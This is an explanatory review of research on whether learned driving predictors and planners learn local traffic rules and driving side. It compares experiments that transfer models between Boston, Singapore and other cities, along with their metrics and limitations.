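A reward for obeying a rule can also teach the wrong behavior. The Tartu cars lost points for crossing a red stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues then ran the model in another simulator, CARLA, and inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car had driven around the line in the oncoming lane. The other 84% occurred because the two simulators in effect had different traffic rules. The car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which was allowed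 in training but counts as a violation in CARLA unless the car is fully inside the junction.

A good benchmark score doesn't show that a planner has learned the traffic rules from its reward. *DriveZero* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner entirely by reinforcement learning, and the planner scored higher on nuPlan than a replay of the recorded human driving. But nuPlan doesn't penalize running a red light, so the score doesn't show whether the planner stops at one.

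### From recorded trajectories to priority to the right

Suppose an engineer wants a predictor to learn priority to the right from recordings of German streets. The engineer cuts each encounter into a short past and a future. In Taş and Wagner's *Words in Motion* (2024), for example, the past lasts 1.1 seconds for the Waymo recordings and 5 seconds for Argoverse 2. Each predictor returns six possible paths with a probability for each. The recordings show who went first but not who had priority, so the network has to learn what distinguishes the cars that went first from the cars that waited.

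A learned model has few examples of such a rule to work with. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) found that passing through intersections made up about 7% of several datasets on where drivers look. In 70% to 80% of those cases, the driver was on the main road or had a green light and didn't have to negotiate with anyone. The other intersection cases make up roughly 1.4% to 2.1% of the data, and only some of them are at unmarked junctions.

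The examples can also fit more than one rule. Where a wide street crosses a narrow one, "the car on the right goes first" and "the car on the wider road goes first" give different predictions only when the car on the right comes from the narrow street. Suppose that happens in 10% of the recorded encounters and everyone obeys the law by yielding to the right. The right-hand rule then predicts every encounter correctly and the width rule predicts 90% of them, so training favors the legal rule by a fairly small margin.

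Now suppose that drivers on the wide street refuse to give way in 60% of those cases. The priority rule then predicts 94% of all encounters and the width rule predicts 96%, so the width rule imitates drivers better even though it gets the law wrong. A large network can instead learn how often drivers go first for each combination of side and width. It would then forecast well in the district where it was trained, but it could still be wrong in a district where road width affects drivers differently.

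These numbers are invented, but drivers do use road width when deciding whether to yield. Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield in ten hypothetical crossings where the right-hand rule applied. Their answers depended on the road's width and the other driver's behavior as well as the other car's direction. One group said they rarely yielded, and another said they always did. Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Confident but incomplete*, cite an earlier finding that drivers treat the straight road at an intersection as the main road when two vehicles meet.

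Sometimes drivers follow an order that isn't in the law. Strelau and Deml had 31 people in a driving simulator approach T-junctions where three cars arrived and each had to yield to another. The law doesn't say who goes first there, yet the drivers generally didn't find the situation ambiguous, and many never looked at one of the other cars. Who went first depended on which direction the drivers came from and the order in which they arrived. A predictor trained on such encounters could correctly learn that pattern, even though it isn't a legal rule.

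A predictor may not need a priority rule. A car that is already slowing down will probably wait, in Germany or anywhere else, so a predictor that relies on braking can be accurate in most encounters. It has the least information a few seconds earlier, when both cars are still at full speed and a warning would be most useful.

Imitation-trained planners have a similar weakness. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that a model that copies an expert can mistake the cause of the expert's actions, so extra information can make it perform worse. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) tests whether a planner merely extends the car's past movement. The test keeps the car's past positions the same and changes its goal, which a planner using this shortcut will miss. A test for priority to the right could similarly keep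 the speeds and distances the same and change which side the other car comes from.

### Looking inside a predictor

Researchers can also look for the rule in the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers. Taş and Wagner trained probes on three predictors, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, and the probes identified a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type with high accuracy. They then took the difference between the hidden states for, say, slow and fast vehicles, and added it to the hidden state for a new scene. The forecast changed accordingly, so the predictor was using that information as well as storing it.

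They did not probe for any traffic rule. They also placed the probes in the part of each network that processes past motion, which is unlikely to contain a rule about the junction ahead. A probe for priority would have to be placed at a later stage, where the network has combined information about the vehicles with the map. The test scenes would need many narrow streets on the right, because otherwise a probe that detected only road width could be mistaken for one that detected priority.

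None of the experiments described here separately tests whether a predictor trained on recordings has learned the rules for priority to the right, turning on red or yielding at roundabouts. There is good evidence that predictors use maps and traffic lights, but it doesn't show that they have learned any of these three rules.

### Law and local habit

Drivers act on habit as well as law, so recordings of their driving reflect both. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked the Waymo recordings against a rule on safe following distance and found that just over half of the drivers strictly followed it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared a German recording with a Chinese one. About 1% of the vehicles in the German scenario and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the "zipper merge" rule, under which cars take turns where a lane ends. The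 German drivers also failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time. A model that fits these recordings well will reproduce the violations too.

Driving habits can differ even where the law is largely the same. In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) studied the four nuPlan cities and found that Boston drivers leave smaller gaps to the car ahead than Pittsburgh drivers. They then fitted the five settings of a standard car-following formula to the recorded traffic in each city. The best-fitting minimum gap was 1 meter in Boston and 2 meters in Pittsburgh, and the maximum acceleration was higher in Boston.

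Vasudevan and colleagues describe Boston's drivers as the most aggressive, but not all the fitted settings support this. The formula multiplies the car's speed by a time gap and adds the result to the minimum distance. The fitted time gap was 1.5 seconds in Boston and 0.5 seconds in Pittsburgh. For a car moving at 5 meters per second behind another at the same speed, the desired gap is therefore 1 + 5 × 1.5 = 8.5 meters in Boston and 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5 meters in Pittsburgh. The settings are better evidence that driving differs between the cities than that one city's drivers are more aggressive.

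The planner AdaptiveDriver observes nearby traffic for two seconds, estimates the settings that describe it, and uses them to simulate how the other cars will respond to each candidate plan. On one set of nuPlan scenarios where other cars react, it scored 93.49 out of 100, compared with 91.79 for a similar planner that assumes other cars keep a constant speed. The best version sorted the recordings into 16 groups by behavior, regardless of city. People drive differently on different streets, so the city is only a rough guide to how they drive.

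Vasudevan and colleagues also left each city out of training in turn. The score in the omitted city fell by no more than 0.4 points, and by only 0.08 in Singapore, even though traffic keeps left there. The driving side mattered little because AdaptiveDriver takes its route from the lane graph and learns only how closely and how sharply other cars drive. None of its five settings describes right of way, so the result is weak evidence of how well a planner would handle a city with a different priority rule. Watching cars follow each other for two seconds can reveal a local habit, but not who goes first at the next unmarked junction.

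### When the predictor has the wrong rule

A predictor should learn violations because it has to forecast when another driver will run a red light. A planner trained on the same recordings may learn to run the light itself. Removing every illegal maneuver from the training data would therefore help the planner but harm the predictor. Some systems use one network for both prediction and planning, which makes this conflict harder to avoid.

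Priority rules affect how a planner predicts other cars will move, as well as what it must do itself. *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for four-way junctions that adjusts its predictions of how other cars will accelerate and brake depending on who has priority. It then chooses a speed that balances risk, travel time and comfort. The planner also handled reasonably well the cases where other cars ignored the priority rule. A learned predictor makes similar predictions, but they follow whatever priority rule was in its training data.

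Suppose a predictor trained in Germany runs in a car in Britain. The car approaches an unmarked crossroads as another car comes from the left. In Germany the other driver would have to wait, so the predictor assigns a high probability to that, and the planner maintains the car's speed. In Britain nobody has priority, and the other driver may keep going too. At 10 meters per second, with firm braking of 4 meters per second squared, the car needs 12.5 meters to stop. If it is 20 meters from the crossing point, it has 7.5 meters, or three quarters of a second, to detect that the other driver isn't waiting and start braking.

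Correcting the planner's own rules wouldn't prevent this. Even if an engineer programmed it with every duty in the British Highway Code, it would still rely on a prediction that the other driver will brake. If the predictor makes the opposite mistake, predicting that others will go when they will wait, the car stops unnecessarily and may end up in a standoff.

The usual accuracy score for predictors can hide all of this because it often counts only the predicted path closest to the one the other car took. If a predictor returns five paths on which the car waits and one on which it goes, it can score well when the car goes. The score would be the same if the predictor had given that path a probability of only 2%, although a planner might reasonably ignore a path that unlikely.

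## What happens when a model trained on one side of the road drives on the other?

A planner that receives the legal direction of every lane has the information it needs to keep left in Singapore, but it may not have learned to use that information. A planner trained to copy Boston drivers can learn either to follow the legal lane directions or to keep right. These behaviors look almost the same in Boston, but in Singapore they put the car on opposite sides of the road.

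Wang and colleagues moved planners between Boston and Singapore in both directions. They also developed a method, NOMAD, that retrains a planner on the map of the new city without recordings of local drivers.

### Moving a planner without retraining it

For each city, Wang and colleagues picked 4,000 nine-second scenes at random from nuPlan, using 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, One-North. The researchers first trained an imitation planner on each city's recordings. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives every moving car in the scene, and a car succeeds if it gets within 2 meters of its goal before the nine seconds are up.

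The Boston planner reached 55.77% of its goals in Boston and 42.25% in Singapore. The Singapore planner reached 55.49% in Singapore and 36.67% in Boston. Switching cities lowered the Boston planner's result by 13.5 percentage points and the Singapore planner's by 18.8. But neither planner did well even in its home city, where each missed more than four goals in ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of recordings.

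In some examples, the planner keeps to the side of the road it was trained on. In one Singapore scene, two cars driven by the Boston planner approach each other. Each drifts to its right, toward the other's lane, and they collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. In a Boston scene, a car driven by the Singapore planner drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third car drifts left until it leaves the road. By the end, three of the four cars have collided and none has reached its goal.

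Collisions were still a small part of the total. The Boston planner failed in 57.7% of its Singapore episodes. It left the road in 36.0% of all episodes and ran out of time in another 20.5%. Failures that involved a collision made up only 3.9%, compared with 11.2% for the Singapore planner in Boston.

These figures probably understate how dangerous the planner's bias toward the right would be on a real street. The same planner drives every car in the simulator, so all the cars share that bias. Two cars in Singapore that have both moved to the right can pass each other safely, so the risk is greatest while they are changing sides. Real oncoming drivers there, however, would stay on the left. The test scenes are also sparse, typically starting with three vehicles, about half of them moving. A car that hits another can carry on in this simulator, and it still counts as a success if it then reaches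 its goal.

### Retraining on the new city's map

NOMAD starts with the Boston planner and a map of Singapore. For each of the 3,200 map segments in the training set, a program generates eight scenes, or 25,600 in all. It places cars in lanes, facing the legal direction, and sets each car's goal by following the lanes forward. Rough figures for the city's traffic density and speeds determine the number of cars and their starting speeds. The planner then trains by self-play for a billion steps, which takes 72 GPU-hours.

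During this practice, the training maximizes

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[(1/H) Σₜ D_KL(π⁰(·|oₜ) ‖ π_θ(·|oₜ))]

θ stands for the planner's adjustable numbers. J_PPO is the objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The reward has only the three terms already described, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. In the second part, π⁰ is the original Boston planner, π_θ is the new one, oₜ is what the car observes at step t, and H is the number of steps. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new planner's action probabilities have moved from the Boston planner's. The weight λ is 0.08.

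Suppose that in some scene the Boston planner would steer right 90% of the time and left 10%. If the new planner steers right only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. If it steers right 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.82, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The planner can therefore change sides if the reward is large enough, but the penalty discourages it from eliminating the old action completely. The penalty also helps the planner keep much of the human way of steering and accelerating, which the reward doesn't cover. With a larger λ, Wang and colleagues got more realistic driving but fewer successes.

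No term in the reward refers to the driving side. The planner can still learn to keep left on the Singapore map because the cars' starting points and goals are in legal lanes, and a car that strays across the road may meet an oncoming car.

| What drives the cars in Singapore | Goals reached | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.45% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.25% | 0.680 |
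| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers, then self-play on Singapore's map | 87.28% to 94.27% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, rounded to the planner's action steps | 88.26% | 0.806 |

Realism measures how probable the recorded human motion is among the planner's simulated runs. It combines nine features, including speed, distance to the nearest object and whether the car leaves the road. The ranges in the NOMAD row cover versions from different stages of training, and the most successful are slightly less realistic. The replayed human driving misses some goals because rounding each movement to a fixed set of steps pushes the car off its recorded path.

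After retraining, failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of episodes, and failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the Boston scene with the head-on collision, the retrained cars all keep right and reach their goals.

Much of this improvement has little to do with changing cities. Moving to Singapore lowered the Boston planner's score by 13.5 points, while NOMAD added 45 to 52. An imitation planner trained on Singapore drivers also scored far below NOMAD. Self-play fixed general weaknesses of the imitation planner, such as running off the road, as well as problems specific to Singapore.

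As a control, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston planner the same kind of self-play in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the planner without self-play, but its success rate leveled off well below NOMAD's. Self-play on the target city's map therefore provides a benefit that extra practice in Boston doesn't. The control can't show how much of that benefit comes from the driving side, because the Singapore map also includes the local lane widths and junctions.

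The imitation planner also matters for realism. A planner that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on the Singapore map with the same reward reached about 99% of its goals, but its realism stayed between roughly 0.65 and 0.70. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to the full method improved results only modestly. A map can apparently replace most of what a planner would learn from local recordings about reaching goals on the correct side of the road.

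Self-play can also produce planners that cooperate only with copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues checked for this by pairing planners from five separate training runs, and the success rates hardly changed. They also let one car drive among replays of recorded traffic. Success fell, as expected when the other cars can't react to make room, but NOMAD still beat the original planner by a large margin.

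The experiment provides less evidence about other local rules. In one Boston scene, a car driven by the Singapore planner enters an intersection without yielding and causes a collision, while the retrained cars get through without one. But they may have learned to avoid each other there without learning who has priority. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture and social conventions among the things a map doesn't capture well.

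### Flipping the map

If the driving side caused most of the drop in performance, a planner's performance should recover when the streets are mirrored to match the side it was trained on. Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, then ran the Boston planner on them without retraining it. They also flipped the Boston scenes and ran the Singapore planner on those.

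| Planner | At home | In the other city | In the other city, flipped | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.77% | 42.25% | 43.96% | 1.71 of 13.52 points, or 13% |
| Singapore | 55.49% | 36.67% | 38.20% | 1.53 of 18.82 points, or 8% |

Even these small gains are uncertain. If each of the 800 test scenes counted once, a 42% success rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, as large as the gain. Using the same scenes before and after the flip makes the comparison more precise, but the true effect could still be close to zero or twice the measured gain.

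The roads themselves explain many of the failures better than the driving side does. In one Singapore scene, two cars driven by the Boston planner drift off a narrow road within 2.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues also moved a planner from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right. Self-play on the new map helped about as much as it did when the driving side changed, so a large gain from NOMAD doesn't imply that the driving side was the problem.

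Switching the driving side has little effect on the score, even though it causes head-on collisions. One reason is that the score counts goals reached, so a car can spend several seconds in the wrong lane of an empty street without lowering its score. Another is that the goal lies in the correct lane. The planner always receives the goal's position, which guides the car back to the correct side even if the planner has learned nothing about left-hand traffic.

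The flip may also have caused new problems. Realism fell from 0.680 to 0.676 in the flipped Singapore scenes and from 0.659 to 0.628 in the flipped Boston scenes. If the flip had only put the planner on its familiar side, its driving should have become more realistic. The flipped scenes may have been unfamiliar in some other way, in which case the test underestimates the effect of the driving side.

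A more direct test would run the Boston planner on a flipped map of Boston. Lane widths, junctions and traffic density would stay the same, so any drop in performance would come from the driving side or from the flipping itself. Wang and colleagues do not report that test. Their results suggest that matching the driving side doesn't by itself fix a planner moved between these two cities, but they don't show that the driving side is safe to ignore.

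### A planner that had never driven on the left

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *TerraZero*. Their planners, developed at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, learn entirely by self-play instead of copying human driving, and the recordings supply only the maps. To study transfer, the team trained five planners on different sets of maps and tested each, without further training, on recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset and the four nuPlan cities.

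Two planners trained only on right-hand traffic did about as well in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as a planner whose training maps included Singapore. The planner trained on Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas scored 0.747 for realism there, and the one trained on the Waymo maps scored 0.753, compared with 0.748 for the planner trained with Singapore. Each score comes from about 100 scenes, so differences this small are not meaningful.

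Wu and colleagues argue that a planner that had memorized right-hand travel would have collapsed in this test. The realism score is weak evidence for that, because none of the nine features that Wang and colleagues list for it records which side of the road a car is on. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, the Boston imitation planner sometimes drove into oncoming traffic in Singapore, yet its realism was only 0.02 lower than that of the planner trained there, while its success rate was 13 points lower. The two groups calculated realism somewhat differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a planner could clearly have serious trouble keeping to the correct side of the road and still lose little realism.

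The safety score is better evidence. It is the lowest of four marks, which are for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the legal direction and leaving enough time to avoid a collision. A planner that drives on the wrong side therefore gets a low score even if it otherwise drives well. In this test the planner controls one car and the others replay their recorded paths, so oncoming traffic in Singapore keeps left.

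The five planners averaged 0.833 for safety in Singapore, among the highest averages of any place tested, although four of them had never trained on a map with left-hand traffic. Those four must have averaged at least 0.79, even if the fifth scored a perfect 1. In Las Vegas, where three of the planners had trained, the average was 0.544. Something about Las Vegas was harder for the planners than the change of driving side.

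The test makes it easier to keep to the correct side than it would be for a car starting a trip alone. Each car begins in its recorded position, already on the left, and the realism score covers only the next eight seconds. On a continuous street, a planner that follows its lane will stay on the correct side. It has to choose a side when it turns into a two-way street, but Wu and colleagues don't report turns separately.

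### Why one planner kept left and the other did not

TerraZero encodes the driving side in the lane geometry. The planner receives up to 200 nearby pieces of road, each with its direction relative to the car. Lanes that point the same way as the car are legal to follow, and lanes that point toward it carry oncoming traffic. Following the legal direction is therefore correct in both Boston and Singapore, as it would be with any lane graph.

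The reward then gives the planner an incentive to use the direction. Every tenth of a second, it subtracts a weight times the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the nearest lane. For a car driving straight against traffic, that angle is π, or about 3.14. The weight varies at random between 0.00025 and 0.025, so the penalty is between 0.0008 and 0.079 per step. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. At the highest weight, a car loses more than that after 1.3 seconds of driving against traffic. At the lowest weight, it loses only 0.2 points over an entire 25.6-second episode. Another term penalizes backing up, but not driving forward in the wrong lane.

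Wang and colleagues' reward has no term for driving on the wrong side, although their maps also include lane directions. Driving on the wrong side therefore affects the reward only if the planner collides, leaves the road or misses its goal.

| | Imitation in Boston | Imitation and then self-play in Boston | TerraZero, trained in US cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the driving habits | Recordings of Boston drivers | The same recordings, then self-play with a penalty for departing from them | Self-play only |
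| Penalty for facing against the lane | None | None | At every step |
| Training scenes | 3,200 recorded scenes | Recorded scenes, with self-play | Generated scenes with varied cars, traffic and reward weights |
| Test in Singapore | 42.25% of goals reached | Better, but far below self-play on Singapore's map | Realism 0.747, against 0.748 for a planner that had trained there |

No experiment varies these differences one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. Self-play alone is unlikely to be the explanation, since the planner trained with self-play in Boston still transferred poorly to Singapore. That planner was also penalized for moving away from the Boston imitation planner, which would tend to preserve a habit of keeping right, while TerraZero had learned no such habit from human driving.

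The penalty for facing against the lane seems the most likely reason the planner drives on the correct side. On an ordinary two-way street in the United States, "keep right" and "follow the lane's direction" lead to the same path, so a planner can't learn from those streets which rule to use. It can learn this from one-way streets, where all lanes point the same way and a car that starts in the left lane can stay there without penalty. TerraZero places cars on lanes at random, so its planner gets many such examples. An imitation planner sees one-way streets only as often as they appear in its recordings, and it gets no separate signal about lane direction.

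AdaptiveDriver's tiny loss in Singapore fits this explanation. Its engineers built that planner to follow the legal direction, and TerraZero seems to have learned to do the same.

Wu and colleagues instead argue that randomization made the planner robust. In each episode, a car's acceleration, steering response and top speed can be anywhere from half to one and a half times normal, and the reward weights also vary. The planner receives these settings as inputs and has to adapt to them. Scripted drivers, parked cars, construction sites and jaywalkers add further variety. Their main evidence is that the choice of training maps hardly mattered. A planner trained on five invented towns averaged 0.720 for realism across all the test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best planner.

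That comparison can't separate the effects of randomization and the lane penalty, because all five planners had both. Randomizing how a car steers should help it stay on a narrow Singapore road, and Wang and colleagues found that leaving the road was the most common failure there. Randomization seems less likely to teach a car to keep left. Each explanation may account for a different part of the result. An experimenter could check by training one planner with the lane penalty but no randomization, and another with the reverse, then running both on a flipped map of their home city.

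The two results may also be closer than they look because of how they were measured. TerraZero's transfer study doesn't report how many goals the planners reached, and Wang and colleagues' success rate doesn't count driving in the wrong direction as a failure. But the planners do differ in skill, and one that misses 44% of its goals where it was trained will struggle in any new city, whichever side of the road traffic uses there.

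Neither study shows that a planner can learn the other local rules in the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, the simulator Wang and colleagues used has no traffic lights, so NOMAD can't have learned anything about turning on red. TerraZero does penalize crossing the stop line on red, and its description gives no exception for right turns. A planner trained on that reward would learn to wait at red lights everywhere, which is legal but wouldn't show whether it could apply a rule that changes at the city line.

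### Three districts with the same driving side

Both of those planners receive lane directions from a map. An end-to-end planner uses a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, so it has to infer the driving side from how the street looks. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained one such planner, SparseDrive, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and then tested it in the dataset's three Singapore districts.

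| Where Fang and colleagues tested the planner | Path error | Collision rate | Path error after adaptation | Collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |

The collision rate was 10 times as high in Queenstown as in Boston, and 51 times as high in Holland Village. Traffic keeps left in both Singapore districts, so the driving side alone can't explain why Holland Village's rate was five times Queenstown's. If the change of side added the same amount to the collision rate everywhere in Singapore, it could account for at most the 0.09-point rise in Queenstown. At least 0.41 of the 0.50-point rise in Holland Village would then be due to something else, such as street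 layout or traffic.

The driving side may not raise the collision rate by the same amount everywhere, though. A planner that keeps right is in much more danger on a busy two-way street than on a one-way street, so a district with more busy two-way streets would have a higher collision rate even though the planner's mistake was the same. The spread between the districts rules out a uniform effect of the driving side as the main cause, but not an effect that depends on the street.

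The path errors suggest that the districts are more alike than their collision rates indicate. The error rose by at least 0.45 meters in all three districts, and the rise in Holland Village was only 0.26 meters above that minimum. Something common to all of Singapore could therefore explain most of the rise, and the driving side is only one candidate. Path error is also more sensitive to wrong-side driving than collision rate is, because a path into an empty oncoming lane increases the error without causing a collision.

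These results are open-loop, so they don't measure how often the planner would collide on the road. The collisions were concentrated in difficult encounters. In the scenes with the strongest interactions between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, the planner's collision rate was 1.15%.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for several planners on nuScenes. Its researchers used 88 Boston frames to make seven predictions about how the planners would behave in Singapore, and fixed them before calculating any Singapore results. Four of the seven held on Singapore frames drawn from a set of 148, but only 60% of the planners' scores on the individual tests stayed within the range estimated in Boston. A developer could therefore apply some general conclusions about a planner from Boston to Singapore, but would have to measure its scores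 again. City and driving side also change together in this test.

The last two columns of the table show the results when Fang and colleagues let the planner adjust itself as it ran. Their method changes 7,680 of SparseDrive's roughly 86 million adjustable numbers, using two signals that need no labels. The first is the network's certainty about the objects it detects, which the method tries to increase. The second is the error between the car's current position and the position the planner had predicted for that moment. The method keeps an update only if it reduces this error, and limits how far the numbers can move from their recent average.

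The adaptation reversed about 45% of the rise in the collision rate in One-North and Queenstown, but only 8% in Holland Village. In the scenes with the strongest interactions, it cut the collision rate from 1.15% to 0.29%. The adapted numbers reset at the end of each scene, so the planner's adjustments to Singapore don't carry over to the next one.

The second signal contains more local information than it would in a self-driving car. Human drivers recorded the nuScenes data, and in Singapore they kept left. Each time the planner predicted a path too far to the right, the recorded position corrected it, so the method was in effect learning from a local driver, a few seconds at a time. If the planner were driving, it could steer into the right-hand lane as planned. The predicted and actual positions would then agree, and there would be no error to correct.

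## Can a driving model be told, or cheaply taught, where it is?

A car can use its satellite receiver to determine which city it is in, so a planner doesn't have to guess the jurisdiction from license plates and lane markings. Engineers can give the planner its location as an input, which is called conditioning, build a separate module for each region, or train the planner briefly on local scenes. Each method can improve the planner's paths in a new place, but a better path doesn't necessarily mean that the planner has learned a local rule.

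### A planner that receives the city as an input

In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a single end-to-end planner, AnyD (which Li and colleagues call GeCo), on recordings each labeled with one of 11 cities. One motivating example is a planner that drives well in San Francisco and then illegally turns right on red in New York City.

AnyD receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed, a navigation command (left, right or forward) and a number identifying the city, but no map. It returns five points along the car's path over the next 2.5 seconds.

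An image network first turns the picture into 512 channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that shows where some visual pattern appears. The city's number selects a row from a table of learned numbers. An attention module then compares that row with the channels and returns a weight for each channel. The planner multiplies the channels by their weights and computes the path from the result:

F_g = Σₕ (αₕ zₕ) ⊗ F

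F stands for the original channels, and ⊗ multiplies each channel by its own weight. The attention module has three parallel parts, called heads. Head h produces the channel weights zₕ, and the single number αₕ sets how much that head counts.

The city therefore controls how strongly the planner responds to each pattern. If one channel responded to red lights and another to a clear road, a row for New York could amplify the first and weaken the second, so that the planner waits. Training sets these weights to the values that best reproduce the recorded drivers' paths.

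Training also includes two contrastive losses, which make matching items more alike and other items less alike. One compares the paths that the planner computes for the different commands, and favors the planner when the path for the actual command is closest to the recorded one. Each recording then helps train the planner for every command, which is useful because turns are rare in the data. The other loss applies to the head weights. For one recording i, leaving out averaging factors, it is

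L = −log [ Σₚ exp(−‖αᵢ − αₚ‖/τ) / Σₐ exp(−‖αᵢ − αₐ‖/τ) ]

Here α stands for the three head weights together, p runs over recordings from the same city, a runs over recordings from all cities, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when the head weights are similar within a city and different between cities. It pushes the head weights of any two cities apart, even if their traffic rules are identical. Singapore's head weights differed from those of the other cities, but so did Miami's, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the tropical scenery.

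### How much the city label helped

| Planner | Average path error over 11 cities |
|---|---|
| Earlier planner, no city label | 1.24 m |
| Redesigned planner, no city label | 1.16 m |
| City label simply added to the inputs | 1.14 m |
| City label through the attention module | 1.09 m |
| The same with both contrastive losses (AnyD) | 1.05 m |

The redesign, which has nothing to do with location, accounts for 0.08 meters of the 0.19-meter difference between the first row and the last. Adding the label in the simplest way gained only 0.02 meters. The attention module gained more, but it also made the network larger. A cleaner control would give the same module a random city label.

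The city label also largely identifies the camera and vehicle, because the recordings come from three datasets that different companies made with different vehicles. A planner could use the label to correct for the camera's position without learning anything about the city's traffic.

With the label, the planner's error in Singapore fell by 0.07 meters, from 1.10 to 1.03, while its average error fell by 0.11. Singapore should have had the largest drop if the label had mainly taught the planner to keep left. Two other planners that received no location did slightly better there, at 1.01 and 1.02 meters. The picture usually shows which side traffic drives on, which may be why the label helped so little in Singapore.

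Zhu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, where they changed one town to left-hand traffic and made drivers and pedestrians more aggressive in another. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, was 0.36 for the earlier planner and 0.50 for AnyD. AnyD differs from the earlier planner in its design as well as the label, and the score combines all three towns, so the label's effect on left-hand driving is unknown.

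AnyD's label for a city doesn't help the planner until it has trained on recordings from that city, because the row of numbers for a twelfth city starts out arbitrary. Later researchers have tried to reduce the local data a planner needs, or to replace the label with a description of local traffic.

### What a driving-side input can and cannot settle

The simplest location input is a single number, say 0 where traffic keeps right and 1 where it keeps left. On an empty road with no markings, it indicates which side to drive on, which the picture does not show. It also determines which way to drive around a roundabout and which side of a two-way street to enter after a turn.

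A driving-side input can't separate Yonkers from the Bronx, because traffic keeps right in both. It can even worsen a planner's decisions about turning on red. Suppose 60% of the training data comes from jurisdiction A, where traffic keeps right and 60% of drivers make the near-side turn on red. Another 15% comes from B, where traffic also keeps right but only 1% turn. The remaining 25% comes from C, where traffic keeps left and only 1% turn. Without any information about location, an imitation-trained planner turns 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 36.4% of the time, including in B. A correct driving-side input rules out C's cautious examples, which happened to suit B. A's share of the relevant data rises to 80%, and the planner now turns 48.2% of the time in B.

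| Input | Differences it can settle | Differences it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Which half of a bare road to use in Boston and Singapore | Priority at unmarked crossings in Britain and Australia |
| Country | Tram priority in Germany and the Netherlands | Turning on red in Montréal and the rest of Québec |
| City | Turning on red in Yonkers and the Bronx | Who goes first at the Place Charles-de-Gaulle and at other roundabouts in Paris |

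The training data also has to show what the input means. In nuScenes and nuPlan, only Singapore has left-hand traffic, so the planner could associate a driving-side input with the city's narrow roads as easily as with keeping left. Mirrored recordings would help break that link by pairing left-hand traffic with American streets.

A city label for turning on red also requires a precise position. AnyD's labels need only a rough location, but at the border between New York City and Yonkers, a 20-meter error can give the model the wrong city's law.

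An engineer could instead describe each jurisdiction by its rules, with one input for whether drivers may turn on red by default and another for whether priority to the right applies. A new city would then not need its own row if the planner had trained in places with each setting. Supplying the rules as text takes this idea further.

### Choosing among regional experts

A company could also train a small module for each region and switch between them. Li and colleagues tested this with a planner that has four such modules, called experts, one each for two university campuses, a suburb and a test site. Each expert is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the planner, whose own numbers stay fixed. They tested the planner on three maps that were new to it, covering a research campus, a suburban district and an open park in Aichi Prefecture, Japan.

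The default used the expert from the nearest training location, the Nagoya University campus, for every scene. Eight other schemes used different criteria to choose an expert. One used scene features such as the number and curvature of lanes. Others favored the expert whose path stayed closest to a lane, whose repeated plans agreed best, or whose path earned the highest reward. None improved on the default's average across the three maps, and six did significantly worse.

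The scheme based on scene features could tell the four training locations apart perfectly, but this did little to help it choose an expert for an unfamiliar place. In the suburban district, it sent nine of the ten scenes to the expert for a Tokyo campus, which roughly doubled the error there.

Even choosing the best of the four paths every time lowered the average error by only 0.9 meters, from 16.0 to 15.1, because none of the experts produced a much better path.

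These errors need some care, because Li and colleagues don't measure the distance from a recorded path. For a plan lasting eight seconds, the lateral offset is

o = maxₜ |yₜ|

where yₜ is the car's sideways distance at time t from a straight line along its starting lane. A car that correctly turns a corner and drives 30 meters down the side street has an offset of about 30 meters. A car that moves into the oncoming lane of a straight road may have an offset of 3.5 meters, and a car that never moves has an offset of zero.

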